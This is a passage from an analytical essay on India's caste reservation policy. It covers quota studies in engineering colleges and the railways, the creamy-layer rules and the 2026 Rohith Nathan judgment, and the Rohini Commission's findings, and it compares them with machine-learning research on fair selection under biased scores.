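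It did not reach the poor, though. The SC applicants' families earned about 8,100 rupees a month in 1996, while the average urban SC household in the state spent only about 2,500 even three years later. Income and spending are different measures, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller. The fall in the number of women is statistically uncertain because the sample is small, but there is reason to believe it, since fewer lower-caste girls than boys finished school and sat the exam, and the state had no quota for women.

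The researchers then estimated the value of the degree by comparing the incomes of applicants above and below each group's cut-off, eight to ten years after the exam. Attending engineering college raised monthly income by roughly 5,500 to 6,200 rupees for lower-caste applicants and by 9,000 to 13,000 for upper-caste ones. The people admitted through a quota clearly benefited. But on these figures, each seat that went to a lower-caste applicant instead of an upper-caste one reduced their combined income by 3,400 to 6,800 rupees a month.

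The second finding is much less secure than the first. People above a cut-off have better marks than people below it, so they might have earned more even without the degree. The usual remedy is to compare only people close to the cut-off. When Bertrand and colleagues did this, the margins of error became so wide that neither group's gain was distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft (Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan 2008) described the programme as costing resources in absolute terms. The published version still reports the estimate but draws no strong conclusions from it.

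Income is also a flawed measure because it can reflect how much a degree helped a graduate without reflecting how good an engineer the college produced. Lower-caste graduates gained less partly because fewer of them went on to work as engineers. If that was because private firms preferred upper-caste recruits, some of the quota's apparent cost is due to discrimination by employers. Some of the lower-caste gain may also have come from reserved government jobs, which would make the quota's cost look smaller.

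The quota moved seats to poorer families than would otherwise have had them, but the better-off half of lower-caste applicants got most of the benefit. The estimated return for the rest was very small.

### Whether quota students keep up

Critics also argue that quotas hurt the students they admit by putting them in courses they are not prepared for, a problem economists call mismatch. Bagde, Epple and Taylor (2016), in *Does Affirmative Action Work?*, tested this on more than 200 engineering colleges in Andhra Pradesh, which all applied the same percentage quotas for disadvantaged castes and for women. Their sample of 53,374 students was far larger than that of the 1996 study. Without the quotas, 26 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women from disadvantaged castes and tribes would not have been at these colleges, according to SabrangIndia's *How Reservations Help Disadvantaged-Caste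 Students Get Higher Education*. The result for women differs from that of the 1996 study, as one would expect, since these colleges had a quota for women.

The researchers compared first-year college marks with school marks for 42,914 of the students and found no sign that the quota had harmed the people it admitted. Disadvantaged-caste students still trailed the others, but they did better in college than at school. They were also more likely to choose the competitive subjects. Among SC men, 36 per cent took electronics and communications and 33 per cent took computer science, compared with 28 and 24 per cent of men in the general category. Epple said the gains came with losses for students who got no preference.

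Frisancho Robles and Krishna (2012), in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education in India*, followed the 2008 graduating class of one elite engineering institute and reached a gloomier conclusion. As in 1996, SC and ST students were poorer than the people they had displaced. But their grades fell further behind those of classmates in the same subject over the course of the degree, especially in the most selective subjects. After adjusting for the kind of student who chooses each subject, they also found that SC and ST students in selective subjects ended up earning less than they would have with an easier one.

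The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The gap in entry marks is widest at an elite institute, while the Andhra Pradesh study covered mostly ordinary private colleges, and its first-year marks could not show a gap that opens in the third year. Students who fall behind their classmates are also not necessarily harmed, since a student near the bottom of a strong class may learn more than they would have near the top of a weak one. The earnings estimate is the only direct evidence of harm here, and it depends on a statistical correction for students' choices in one year group at one institute. I would give the large study more weight for the general claim but still consider the small one for elite institutes.

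*Caste and Meritocracy in India* (Gupta, Munshi and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, reports older figures that fit this pattern. In the 1980s, 84 per cent of SC and ST students at the Indian Institutes of Technology graduated, against 94 per cent of the others. Of the students whom colleges admitted through quotas in 1965–66, only 36 per cent finished. The IIT figures show a real gap, but also that most of the SC and ST students, whom the entrance exam had ranked far below their classmates, completed one of the hardest degrees in the country.

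### Railways, teachers and civil servants

The judges in *Rangachari* were worried about performance on the job. Deshpande and Weisskopf (2014) studied the same employer, the Indian Railways, in *Does Affirmative Action Reduce Productivity?* With about 1.4 million workers, it was the largest employer in the world with quotas. They collected figures for eight of its regional zones, including the Southern Railway, for each year from 1980 to 2002, a total of 184 observations.

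Their method was to estimate how much traffic a zone should carry given its equipment, staff and fuel, and then to see whether zones did better or worse than this when more of their staff were SC or ST. The equation is a standard one:

ln(output) = b₀ + b₁ ln(capital) + b₂ ln(labour) + b₃ ln(fuel) + b₄ time + u

The leftover term u is productivity, the output that the inputs do not explain. Quotas in the higher grades often went unfilled, to different degrees in different places, so the SC and ST share varied enough to compare. The two researchers cared most about the top two grades, the officers and professionals. Few SC or ST applicants would have reached those grades without a quota, so their share there is a fair measure of how much the quota changed who did the work. Their share is not a fair measure in the lowest grade, where many SC workers would have got jobs anyway.

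They found no evidence that a higher share reduced productivity. For the top grades, the estimate was positive, at 0.87 (standard error 0.33), after they dropped a dozen observations that looked like recording errors. A second technique, which compares each zone with the best performers instead of assuming an equation, gave mostly small positive results, a few statistically significant.

I don't think the positive results deserve much weight. They appear in only some versions of the analysis and are strongest without the doubtful data. The lack of a negative result is more informative, but the estimates are imprecise. The estimate for the share of all staff was −0.47 with a standard error of 0.55, which is compatible with either a sizeable loss or a gain.

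The railways did not assign workers to zones at random. Deshpande and Weisskopf considered alternative explanations, for instance that well-run zones attracted better SC and ST staff. They argued, plausibly, that national exams, vacancies and transfers left managers little control over whom they got. They had no data by zone on punctuality. A newspaper had predicted in 1990 that quotas would increase accidents, but they found that the national accident rate fell steadily while the SC and ST share in the top grades rose. This doesn't show that quotas reduced accidents, because any two steady trends can correlate this way, and signals and track were improving over the same years.

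Two other studies get closer to the question by looking at individuals. Bhavnani and Lee (2021), in *Does Affirmative Action Worsen Bureaucratic Performance?*, linked the recruitment records of India's elite civil servants to how well their districts ran the national scheme that guarantees paid work to rural households. Officers who had entered through a quota did no worse than the rest. Because the scheme serves the poor, an officer's background may help more there than in, say, tax collection. In engineering colleges, Fairlie, Khanna and colleagues (2023) found that students got slightly better course grades under teachers hired through a quota. Quota students had lower grades than others but were no more likely to drop out.

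The job studies agree with each other more than the college studies do, perhaps because the job exams had already turned away so many people. The civil service exam selects well under one per cent of its candidates, so even an officer from a reserved category has outscored almost all the others, and the remaining differences between successful candidates may have little bearing on how well they do the job. Score differences may matter more at an engineering college that admits one student with 490 marks out of 900 and another with 182. None of this evidence covers pilots or surgeons, the sort of posts that Jeevan Reddy had in mind.

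### When the score is wrong

If an algorithm picks the people with the highest scores, and the score measures exactly what the institution wants, then any constraint on the selection can only lower the total or leave it the same, because the unconstrained list was already the best one. The fear that quotas reduce efficiency rests on this reasoning, which doesn't hold if the score is wrong in a way that depends on the group.

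Take the ten applicants again. Suppose the exam subtracts the same number of marks, d, from every OBC and SC applicant, because they had worse schools or because the examiners marked them down. Their true ability is their score plus d. The single cut-off selects one reserved-category applicant, so the true total of its five is 440 + d. The two-step procedure selects three, so its true total is 428 + 3d. The quota does better when

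428 + 3d > 440 + d, which means d > 6.

| Marks subtracted | Single cut-off | Two-step procedure | Best possible five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 428 | 440 |
| 6 | 446 | 446 | 449 |
| 10 | 450 | 458 | 458 |
| 20 | 460 | 488 | 493 |

For a penalty between 9 and 15 marks, the quota picks the best five people. Above 15 marks the quota is too small, because Hari should also have a post. The reserved seats work here because applicants compete for them only against others from the same category. Farid and Hari have lost the same number of marks, so the error cancels when they are compared. An institution that knew the penalty d could add it back and get the best five every time. A quota is useful when there is good reason to think that the score is biased but no good estimate of the size of the bias.

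Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) introduced this idea into computer science in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*. In their model, a hiring committee draws up a shortlist from two groups. Potential has the same distribution in both groups, with a few people far better than the rest, but the committee unknowingly divides its estimate of everyone in one group by a fixed factor. As a remedy, they studied the Rooney Rule, which American football teams use for senior jobs and which requires at least one person from the underrated group on the shortlist. This reserved place can raise or lower the true quality of the list, depending on how strong the bias is, how large the underrated group is and how rare outstanding candidates are.

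Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) extended this result from shortlists to full rankings in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*. They proved that simple minimum shares can recover almost all the lost quality under some natural assumptions, and tested them on marks from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, by Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), showed that equal selection rates can also raise quality when places are scarce and scores are unbiased but noisier for one group, because that group otherwise takes too many of the top places by luck. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2020) found conditions under which requiring equal true-positive rates restores the accuracy of a model trained on records that wrongly mark down one group. Other work deals with people who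 belong to two underrated groups, for whom a separate constraint on each group may not be enough.

Nearly all of this assumes that the groups have equal underlying ability. Gupta and colleagues make the same assumption about castes when they infer from unequal outcomes that India is still far from a true meritocracy. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for inborn ability, but it is much harder to defend for the ability that a second-year engineering course demands, after eighteen years of unequal schooling. A score can accurately measure what someone can do today and still be a poor guide to what they could have done. A college has four years to teach its students, so it has more reason to look past current scores than an airline that needs a pilot immediately.

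The Indian studies do not give a value for d. If entry marks understated SC ability by a fixed amount, SC students should do better in college than others who entered with the same mark. The Andhra Pradesh results lean slightly that way, and the elite institute's results lean against it. The comparison is also hard to make because, in the 1996 exam, an SC student with 300 marks got in and an upper-caste applicant with 300 did not, so there is no upper-caste classmate to compare. Still, without the quota nobody would have learned how SC students with 300 marks perform in college. Similarly, an algorithm that rejects everyone it scores low yields no data on how those people would have performed. A constraint that makes it select some of them produces data that could show the score to be wrong.

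### Selecting people who then fail

Even a constraint that costs the institution little can be bad for the people it is meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with the example of a bank. A borrower who repays a loan gains credit score, and one who defaults loses it. If a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), a repayment adds c₊ to the score and a default changes it by c₋, a negative number, then the expected change is

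Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

Adding this up over everyone in a group who gets a loan gives the change in the group's average score.

A fairness constraint can lower a disadvantaged group's average score. In an invented example, a repayment adds 50 points and a default takes away 100, so a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Of the group's 100 members, the 20 safest repay with probability 0.9 and gain 35 points each on average, while the next 40 repay with probability 0.5 and lose 25 each. If the bank lends only to the safest 20, the group's average score rises by 7 points. If the bank lends to 60 per cent of another group and selection-rate parity forces it to lend to 60 per cent of this one, the average falls by 3.

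Liu and colleagues proved that requiring either parity or equal true-positive rates can help a group, leave it where it was or harm it, and that parity sometimes harms a group when equal true-positive rates would not. A bank that maximises profit never lowers the group's average credit score, as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average. Their experiments on American credit scores from 2003 fitted the theory. They also found that the harmful cases become rarer when the bank underestimates how well the group repays because, as in the exam example, selecting more people from below the cut-off is less risky for everyone if those people are better than they look.

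They list college admission as another case their model covers, with dropping out in place of default. On the evidence from India, quotas have mostly not harmed the students they admitted. Those students earned more than they would have without the degree, and the Andhra Pradesh study found no academic harm. The 36 per cent completion rate of the 1960s would be an example of harm if those who left gained nothing from their years at college. The most likely modern example is the selective subjects at the elite institute, although students there chose their subject and could have taken an easier one, whereas the model assumes that everyone who gets an offer accepts it.

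The education gap between groups has narrowed over the longer run. Gupta and colleagues report that SC and ST adults averaged 2.1 years of education in 1987 and 6.0 in 2011, while the average for everyone else rose from 4.3 to 7.6. These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that quotas held SC and ST groups back. They are weak evidence that quotas caused the improvement, however, because most of it came from primary and secondary schooling, where there are almost no quotas, and because caste networks that help members find work may have contributed.

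Liu and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants to raise the group's position could drop the fairness constraint and directly maximise the group's average improvement, while limiting the institution's losses. In the lending example, this would mean lending only to the 20 safest borrowers. The approach needs a reliable estimate of how each person would fare if selected, which a biased score does not give.

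## Excluding the better-off from a quota: Rohith Nathan (2026)

In the ten-applicant example, a quota could correct a biased exam because the bias lowered every OBC and SC applicant's score by the same amount. Real categories are not that uniform. A civil servant's daughter and a farm labourer's daughter may belong to the same backward caste, but the civil servant's daughter has probably had better schools, more coaching and more time to study. Officials still rank the two by score within the quota, so she has the same kind of advantage over the labourer's daughter that general-category applicants have over both.

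### How a quota drifts

Suppose 1,000 members of a category compete for 50 reserved seats, leaving the open seats aside. In this invented example, 200 of them come from better-off families and score 60 on average, while the other 800 average 45. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of each subgroup score within 10 marks of its average. The cut-off c is the score that exactly 50 people reach:

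200 × [1 − Φ((c − 60)/10)] + 800 × [1 − Φ((c − 45)/10)] = 50

Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. Solving the equation gives a cut-off of about 68. About 42 of the 200 better-off applicants (21 per cent) reach it, compared with about 8 of the other 800 (1 per cent), so the better-off fifth of the category fills 84 per cent of its quota.

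The result depends on the gap between the subgroups and on how scarce the seats are. With a gap of 5 marks, the better-off would still get 20 of the 50 seats, twice their share of the applicants. With the original gap but 200 seats, their share of the seats would fall from 84 to 59 per cent, because the cut-off would be low enough for many more of the others to reach. The drift is therefore worst for the most sought-after posts.

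If officials exclude the 200, the cut-off falls to about 60 and the whole quota goes to the other 800. The average score of the people selected falls from about 73 to 65. In the 1996 engineering admissions, the SC entrants came from families far richer than the average SC household, which suggests that quota places do drift towards better-off members of the group in practice.

### From a judge's remark to a memorandum

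The term "creamy layer" goes back at least to a commission on backward classes in Tamil Nadu in 1971. Justice Krishna Iyer used it in *Thomas*, the 1976 case about Kerala's clerks, where he warned that the benefits of reservation were mostly "snatched away by the top creamy layer" of the backward classes. The outcome did not depend on this remark. In the same year, in *K. S. Jayasree v. State of Kerala*, the Supreme Court approved a simple income limit. Kerala had restricted certain communities' college quota to families earning less than 10,000 rupees a year, after a state commission found that only the rich members of those communities were using it.

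In 1992, *Indra Sawhney* made it compulsory to exclude better-off families from the OBC quota, with eight of the nine judges in favour. They reasoned that an OBC family that has risen to the level of the forward castes is equal to them, so giving it a special benefit violates equality, as does treating it the same as the poorest members of its own caste, who are not its equals. Justice Sahai, who dissented on the quota itself, wanted every candidate to disclose their parents' income. He also wanted to exclude the children of people in senior posts, to stop a few families monopolising the reserved jobs.

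Justice Jeevan Reddy was more careful about income. He imagined a member of a carpenter caste who goes to the Middle East to work as a carpenter. The man's earnings are high by Indian standards, but his social position at home may not have changed, and Jeevan Reddy doubted that his children should lose the quota. If the same man came to own a factory and employ other people, his status would have risen too. On this view, officials should look for social advancement, and income is only a sign of it. The Court gave the government four months to write the criteria.

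An expert committee drafted the exclusion rules, and the government issued them on 8 September 1993 in an Office Memorandum, a formal executive instruction. The memorandum has six categories of exclusion, most of which depend on the jobs of an applicant's parents. The children of the President, judges of the higher courts, other holders of constitutional posts, and army officers ranked colonel or above cannot use the quota.

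For children of civil servants, the test depends on the grade at which a parent entered government service. Posts are ranked from Group A, the senior officers, down to Group D. An applicant is outside the quota if a parent was recruited directly into Group A, or if the father entered in Group B and reached Group A by the age of 40. If the father entered as a Group C clerk and reached Group A by 40, the applicant still qualifies. Treating the children of same-ranked officers differently makes sense if the aim is to measure how much of a head start the family had. The applicant's own job and income do not count, and neither do those of a husband or wife.

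The sixth category is an income and wealth test for everybody else. It excludes applicants whose parents' gross income exceeds a limit for three consecutive years, or whose wealth is above the exemption limit in the Wealth Tax Act. Income from salaries and farming does not count. The committee cared mainly about social status, and a long-serving clerk can earn a lot without any change in status.

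The income limit was 100,000 rupees a year in 1993. The government raised it to 250,000 in 2004, 450,000 in 2008, 600,000 in 2013 and 800,000 in 2017, and it was still at that level in March 2026.

### The letter of 2004

Under the 1993 criteria, employees of state-owned companies (public sector undertakings, or PSUs), banks, universities and private firms were to count like civil servants in equivalent posts, but somebody first had to decide which posts were equivalent. Until then, only the income and wealth test would apply. That test ignored salaries, so a company director with a large salary and no other income would pass it.

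On 14 October 2004 the personnel department issued a clarifying letter. Where nobody had yet matched the posts, officials were to compare the parents' salary and their other income with the limit separately, and exclude the applicant if either one exceeded it. With the limit at 250,000 rupees, a family with 240,000 from a salary and 240,000 from a shop would qualify, while a family with 260,000 from a salary alone would not. The salary of a government servant still did not count.

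Several candidates in the Civil Services Examination, which fills India's senior administrative, police and diplomatic posts, lost their OBC status under this rule. Supreme Court Observer's *Determination of Creamy Layer for PSU Employees* (2026) contains the full judgment in their case. Rohith Nathan ranked 174th in the 2012 examination. His father worked for HCL Technologies, a private company, on a salary above the limit. Nathan won a place in the police service without the quota, but he wanted the foreign service, for which he needed an OBC vacancy. G. Babu's father was a senior engineer at a state-owned mining company.

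The clearest example is Ibson Shah, who sat the examination in 2016 and 2017. Shah's father, who died in 2012, had joined the Kerala government as a clerk. Shah's mother also joined in a clerical post, at a finance company owned by the same government, and by then earned more than 600,000 rupees a year. Her salary put Shah in the creamy layer, but it would not have counted if she had done similar work in a government office.

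Shah's lawyers also described a rule that changed during the examination. In 2016 the department asked state governments whether a company post was comparable to a government one. In 2017 it began to demand a formal order. Kerala issued one in May 2018, and the department objected that the order came after the closing date for applications.

A tribunal and the High Courts of Madras, Delhi and Kerala decided for the candidates, and the government appealed to the Supreme Court. The government's best argument was that ignoring salaries would let the children of highly paid executives claim to be backward and take posts from OBC applicants with a better claim. It added that its own delay in matching posts should not give such families a windfall.

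The candidates could counter this with what the government had told the same Court in the *Neil Aurelio Nunes* litigation over medical seats. The government had said that the 800,000-rupee limit for EWS included salaries, but that the equal limit for OBCs did not.

### The judgment of 11 March 2026

Justices Narasimha and Mahadevan dismissed the appeals in an opinion by Mahadevan. They first held that a letter of clarification cannot add a condition to the policy it explains. The 1993 memorandum had come out of an expert committee and gone before Parliament, but a parliamentary committee could not trace the origin of the 2004 letter in the department's files and thought it had confused the position more than clarified it. The judges regarded income as a "surrogate measure" to be used where nobody had matched the posts, and held that it could not replace the status of the parent's post.

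Second, they held that the salary rule amounted to "hostile discrimination". The Constitution allows the State to classify people if there is a real difference between them and that difference is connected to the purpose of the classification. The purpose here was to exclude socially advanced families from the quota. Two clerks of the same grade are equally advanced, whoever pays them, so a rule that excluded the children of only one had no connection to that purpose.

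This reasoning is convincing for clerks but less so for executives, as a comparison of two kinds of family shows. Both have a salary above the limit and little other income.

| Parent | In government | In a company with unmatched posts, under the 2004 letter | In the same company, after the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined as a clerk, long service | Eligible | Excluded | Eligible |
| Joined directly as a senior officer or executive | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible until posts are matched |

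The judges removed the inequality in the first row but created one in the second. The government later made this complaint itself, saying that the ruling could let affluent families qualify (Ranjan, 2026, *Why SC order on OBC creamy layer has rollout issues*). The government can fix this by matching the posts, which it has had more than thirty years to do. It did so for its own central companies in October 2017, when it placed board members and managers in the creamy layer unless they earned less than 800,000 rupees.

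The Court gave the government six months to reconsider the claims of the candidates and of others who had joined the case. Officials were to create extra posts where necessary, as the department had already promised the parliamentary committee. Nobody who had taken a post under the old rule would have to give it up.

### The order of 6 November 2026

The government missed the deadline and returned to the Court with requests that Justice Narasimha (2026) set out in *Union Of India vs Rohith Nathan And Anr Etc*. It asked for the judgment to apply only to future selections, for two years to match the posts, and for permission to use the old rule for the 2025 examination, whose results had come out five days before the judgment. The Solicitor General warned that applying the judgment to past selections could affect more than 669,000 reserved vacancies filled over ten years, including 370,000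 for OBCs.

Those numbers are a poor measure of the problem because they count everyone who got a reserved post, not the people the salary rule wrongly kept out. Lawyers for the candidates had also told the Court that only the civil services examination applied the rule. If they were right, the rule did not affect most of the 370,000 vacancies.

The judges saw "no convincing or reasonable justification" for postponing their ruling, as The New Indian Express reported in *SC reaffirms stand on OBC creamy layer criteria, says no prospective application* (2026), but they let completed selections, promotions and seniority stand. People with similar claims before other courts or officials can rely on the Court's reading of the memorandum, and their cases will be decided individually. Allocation from the 2025 examination was still in progress, so the new reading governs it, according to IANS's *Parents'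 salary income cannot determine OBC creamy layer status, reiterates SC* (2026). The government got two more months to comply. The judges set no date for matching the posts, which they considered a matter for the executive and the legislature.

The people who gain most are therefore those who went to court and those who sat the 2025 examination. An OBC candidate whom the salary rule excluded in, say, 2018 and who never sued is in a much weaker position. Candidates like this were the most disadvantaged by the protection given to people who had relied on the old rule.

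### Scheduled Castes and Tribes

Jeevan Reddy confined his 1992 discussion of the creamy layer to OBCs, and whether to extend it to Scheduled Castes and Tribes has been in dispute ever since. Justice Desai had already raised the idea in *Vasanth Kumar* in 1985. He accepted that one generation could not undo thousands of years of exploitation, but he would have refused preference to SC and ST members who had already benefited and improved their position.

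In *Ashoka Kumar Thakur v. Union of India* (2008), which upheld the OBC quota in central colleges, the Court said that the creamy-layer principle did not apply to SC and ST. Five judges took a different view in *Jarnail Singh v. Lachhmi Narain Gupta* (2018), a case about promotions. Only Parliament can change the lists of Scheduled Castes and Tribes, but the judges reasoned that an exclusion leaves the caste on its list and removes only those individuals who have "come out of untouchability or backwardness" because they belong to the creamy layer. In 2019 the government asked for a larger bench to reconsider the ruling.

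Justice Gavai went further in *Davinder Singh*, the 2024 case on dividing the SC quota. He questioned whether the child of a senior civil servant could be treated as the equal of an SC child at a village school, and said States must develop a policy for identifying the creamy layer among SC and ST, with criteria that could differ from those for OBCs. In his view, someone who had become a peon or a sweeper through reservation would still be backward, but someone who had reached the top of public life would not. Three of the other six judges agreed with him. But the case was about a different question, so lawyers disagree about whether this part of the judgment is binding.

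The central government has refused to act on it. Its affidavit of August 2026, which The Pioneer reported in *Creamy layer principle not applicable to quotas for SCs, STs* (2026), opposes two petitions. One asks for income-based priority within every reserved category, and the other would exclude the children of SC and ST members who have held constitutional or senior government posts. The government relied on *Ashoka Kumar Thakur* and argued that no court had specifically held the principle applicable to SC and ST. That argument is hard to reconcile with *Jarnail Singh*, at least for promotions. The government also said that any such change should follow a thorough study of who benefits from the quotas now. This is sensible, though the government is better placed than the petitioners to carry out the study.

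The main disagreement is about what the quota is for. The government said reservation policy is "not solely based on economic status" but on historical and social criteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Why goverment doesn't want to extend 'creamy layer' principle for Scheduled Caste* (2026). Opponents of exclusion go further and argue that untouchability persists even when a family becomes wealthy. A landlord who refuses to let to SC families does so whatever the parents earn. The SC and ST students who reported hostile attitudes at an Indian Institute of Technology had already won places at an elite college. If the quota compensates for stigma, the assumption in *Jarnail Singh* that a good post takes a person out of untouchability was wrong.

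But stigma cannot justify every result of a score-based quota. If a rich and a poor SC applicant both face stigma, and only the poor one had bad schools, the poor one has two disadvantages and the quota corrects for only one. This supports giving the poorer applicant priority, but it does not show that the richer one should lose the quota entirely.

Giving poorer applicants priority, rather than excluding the better-off, also helps fill the quota. Suppose the institution in the worked example requires a minimum mark of 62. Only about 36 of the 800 poorer applicants reach it. If officials exclude the better-off, 14 of the 50 seats stay empty or go to another category. If they give the poorer applicants first call, better-off members of the category fill those 14 seats. Priority therefore seems the better design for SC and ST quotas, which have often gone unfilled in higher posts. The petition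 for income-based priority comes close to this design.

### Fair between groups, unfair within them

Any constraint on the number of people selected from each group cannot detect the drift in the worked example. The category has 1,000 applicants and 50 seats both before and after the exclusion, so its selection rate stays at 5 per cent and it meets the same minimum share. An auditor who checks selection-rate parity would get the same result for a quota that serves the richest fifth and for one that serves everyone else. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs data on family background within the group, which a data set with a single column for caste does not contain.

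The research concept of within-group fairness runs counter to the creamy-layer rule. *Within-group fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) starts with a college that trains a model to accept men and women at similar rates. The constrained model accepts one woman, A, and rejects another, B, although an unconstrained model would have done the reverse. This can happen because training under a constraint may change the weight of every input, whereas a simple quota would only lower the women's cut-off. B can fairly complain that a measure meant to help women took away her place and gave it to a woman with a lower score in the unconstrained model.

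To measure such swaps, let a₁₀ be the proportion of a group whom the unconstrained model accepts and the constrained one rejects, and let a₀₁ be the proportion for whom the reverse is true. For every group, Kim and colleagues require that

min(a₁₀, a₀₁) < δ

where δ is a small tolerance. If a constraint only lowers a group's cut-off, some members gain and none lose, so a₁₀ is zero and the group passes. They add a penalty for swaps to the training objective, and report that this reduced them without making the model less accurate or less fair between groups.

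The creamy-layer rule fails this test by design. Compared with the ordinary quota, excluding the better-off removes 42 people and brings in 42 with lower scores, so a₁₀ and a₀₁ are both 4.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that historical bias affects comparisons between groups but not comparisons between members of the same group, though they acknowledge that this needs more debate. The creamy-layer doctrine exists because Indian judges thought this assumption was false for OBCs.

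In the worked example, suppose that the exam understates the ability of each of the 800 poorer applicants by d marks and measures the 200 others correctly. Excluding the better-off lowers the total score of those selected by about 435 marks, but it brings in 42 more poorer applicants, whose true ability is d marks higher than their score. It therefore raises the total ability of those selected only if d is above about 10, two-thirds of the 15-mark gap between the subgroups. Below that, the institution gives up some ability to spread the seats more widely. That may still be right, since the purpose of an OBC quota is to help people who are backward, but the designer should know whether the exclusion raises or lowers the total ability of those selected.

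### The exclusion test as a classifier

Deciding who is in the creamy layer is a classification problem. The target is social advancement, which can't be observed directly, so the 1993 criteria use proxies such as a parent's grade, how the parent reached it, and income. The test makes errors in both directions. Before the judgment it excluded Ibson Shah from the quota, although both his parents had joined as clerks, and it now admits the children of some executives.

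A few missed cases can do a lot of damage, because the better-off applicants whom the test misses come from the group with the best scores. Suppose the test catches only 160 of the 200 better-off applicants and wrongly excludes 40 of the other 800, and that its errors are unrelated to scores.

| Rule | Cut-off | Seats for the better-off | Seats for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 68 | 42 | 8 |
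| Perfect test | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Test with errors | 62 | 17 | 33 |

The 40 better-off applicants whom the test fails to exclude are one in twenty of those still competing, but they win a third of the seats. Of the 40 applicants it wrongly excludes, only about two would have won a seat. If only seats mattered, failing to exclude better-off applicants would be the more serious error. But wrongful exclusion harms identifiable people who have done nothing wrong, and who are the ones who go to court.

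The errors in *Rohith Nathan* were also unevenly spread, because the department used a good proxy, the parent's grade, for one set of families and a worse one, salary, for another. Machine-learning systems have the same problem when a feature is missing for some applicants and the designer fills the gap with a substitute. The overall error rate can look acceptable while nearly all the wrongful exclusions fall on those applicants. The Kerala High Court held that the government's failure to match the posts could not count against the candidates. The equivalent for an algorithm would be to test the error rate separately for applicants with missing data, and to resolve doubts in their favour when the institution failed to collect the data.

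Thresholds go out of date as well. An OBC family with a steady business income of 700,000 rupees was over the limit in 2016 and under it in 2018, so two sisters who applied two years apart could get different results with the same family income. Between revisions, inflation pushes more families over the limit each year. From 1993 to 2017 the limit grew by about 9 per cent a year, and at that rate it would now be about 1.7 million rupees, more than double its actual level. The National Commission for Backward Classes had already proposed 1.5 million in 2015. The wealth test is even more outdated, because it refers to the exemption limit of a tax that India abolished in 2015.

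A designer could link the threshold to prices or wages, which stops it drifting but doesn't correct a bad starting value. Excluding a fixed percentage, such as the richest tenth of the group, never goes out of date, but it removes the same share whether the group is getting richer or poorer. Either would be better than a threshold that someone has to remember to update.

The 2004 letter was in effect an undocumented change to a classifier in use. Nobody could find out who had proposed it or why, and it determined people's careers for years before a court examined it. The judges compared the letter with the procedure that had produced the original criteria and refused to give it the same force as those criteria. An institution could apply that standard to its own software by requiring the same review and written reasons for changing an eligibility rule as for creating one.

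## Dividing a quota among unequal subgroups: Davinder Singh (2024)

Removing rich families from a quota does little for a caste whose schools are so poor that hardly any of its members reach the cut-off. In *Indra Sawhney* the judges allowed a further remedy for OBCs, splitting their quota. Justice Jeevan Reddy imagined goldsmiths sharing a quota with vaddes, the traditional stone-cutters of Andhra Pradesh. He wrote that the goldsmiths, being far less backward, "would take away all the reserved posts" (quoted in Law and Other Things, *Caste Census and Sub-Classification within Reservations*). By 2023 eleven states and territories had split their OBC quotas, according to Mukherjee's *Rohini Commission decoded*, but the central 27 per cent quota was still a single pool.

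### What the Rohini Commission found

In October 2017 the central government appointed a commission under G. Rohini, a retired chief justice of the Delhi High Court, to find out how unevenly OBC castes shared the quota. It had twelve weeks to report and took almost six years. In 2018 it analysed about 130,000 central jobs and college admissions that had gone to OBCs through the quota. The central OBC list has 2,633 entries, and the places were spread among them like this:

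| Entries on the list | Share of entries | Share of quota places |
|---|---|---|
| 983 | 37% | none |
| 994 | 38% | 2.68% |
| The other 656 | 25% | about 97% |

Ten entries took a quarter of the places. The Wire names Yadavs, Kurmis, Jats and Vokkaligas among the castes that gained most. The Commission later added data up to 2018 and found the same pattern, its members told ThePrint (*Less than 1% of OBC castes corner 50% reservation benefits*). Because one entry can cover several castes, the list names between 5,000 and 6,000 castes, and the 983 entries with no places contain about 20 per cent of them. Reports that 37 per cent of castes got nothing are counting entries, so they describe the same finding as reports that give 20 per cent.

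These figures don't show how unequally the quota is divided, because nobody knows how many people belong to each caste. If the ten most successful entries contain a quarter of all OBC people, they received exactly their share. The last full caste count India published is from the 1931 census. G. Karunanidhy, secretary of a federation of OBC employees, raised the lack of current data as an objection in Mohanty (2023), *OBC groups question sub-categorisation without updated data, call for caste census*.

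The objection is weaker for the castes that got nothing. Suppose that 560 million Indians are OBC (40 per cent of 1.4 billion) and that each had the same chance of a place. There would be one place for every 4,300 people. A caste of 4,300 would get one place on average, but 37 per cent of the time it would get none by chance. A caste of 20,000 would get none only about 1 per cent of the time. A zero is therefore strong evidence of exclusion for a caste of 20,000 but almost no evidence for a caste of 2,000, and the Commission noted that many castes on the list were small. As a group, however, the bottom 1,977 entries are under-represented unless they make up less than 3 per cent of the OBC population, which is hard to believe because they are three-quarters of the list.

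Population matters even more for the remedy. Press reports described a plan to give 10 of the 27 points to castes that had received nothing, 10 to those with some benefits and 7 to those with the most. National Herald's *Rohini Commission report on OBC reservations triggers speculation* quoted sources in the Commission as saying that no community would suffer a significant loss. That cannot be true if the new groups fill their places, because the bottom group's 10 points are 37 per cent of the quota and now go to other castes. Whether 37 per cent is too much or too little depends on how many people the bottom group contains. The Commission asked for a survey of more than a million households to establish this, but did not get one.

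The Commission gave its final report to the President on 31 July 2023. Two years later the government had not published it, and the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment said in a parliamentary answer, *Rohini Commission for Reservation* (2025), that it had not received the report.

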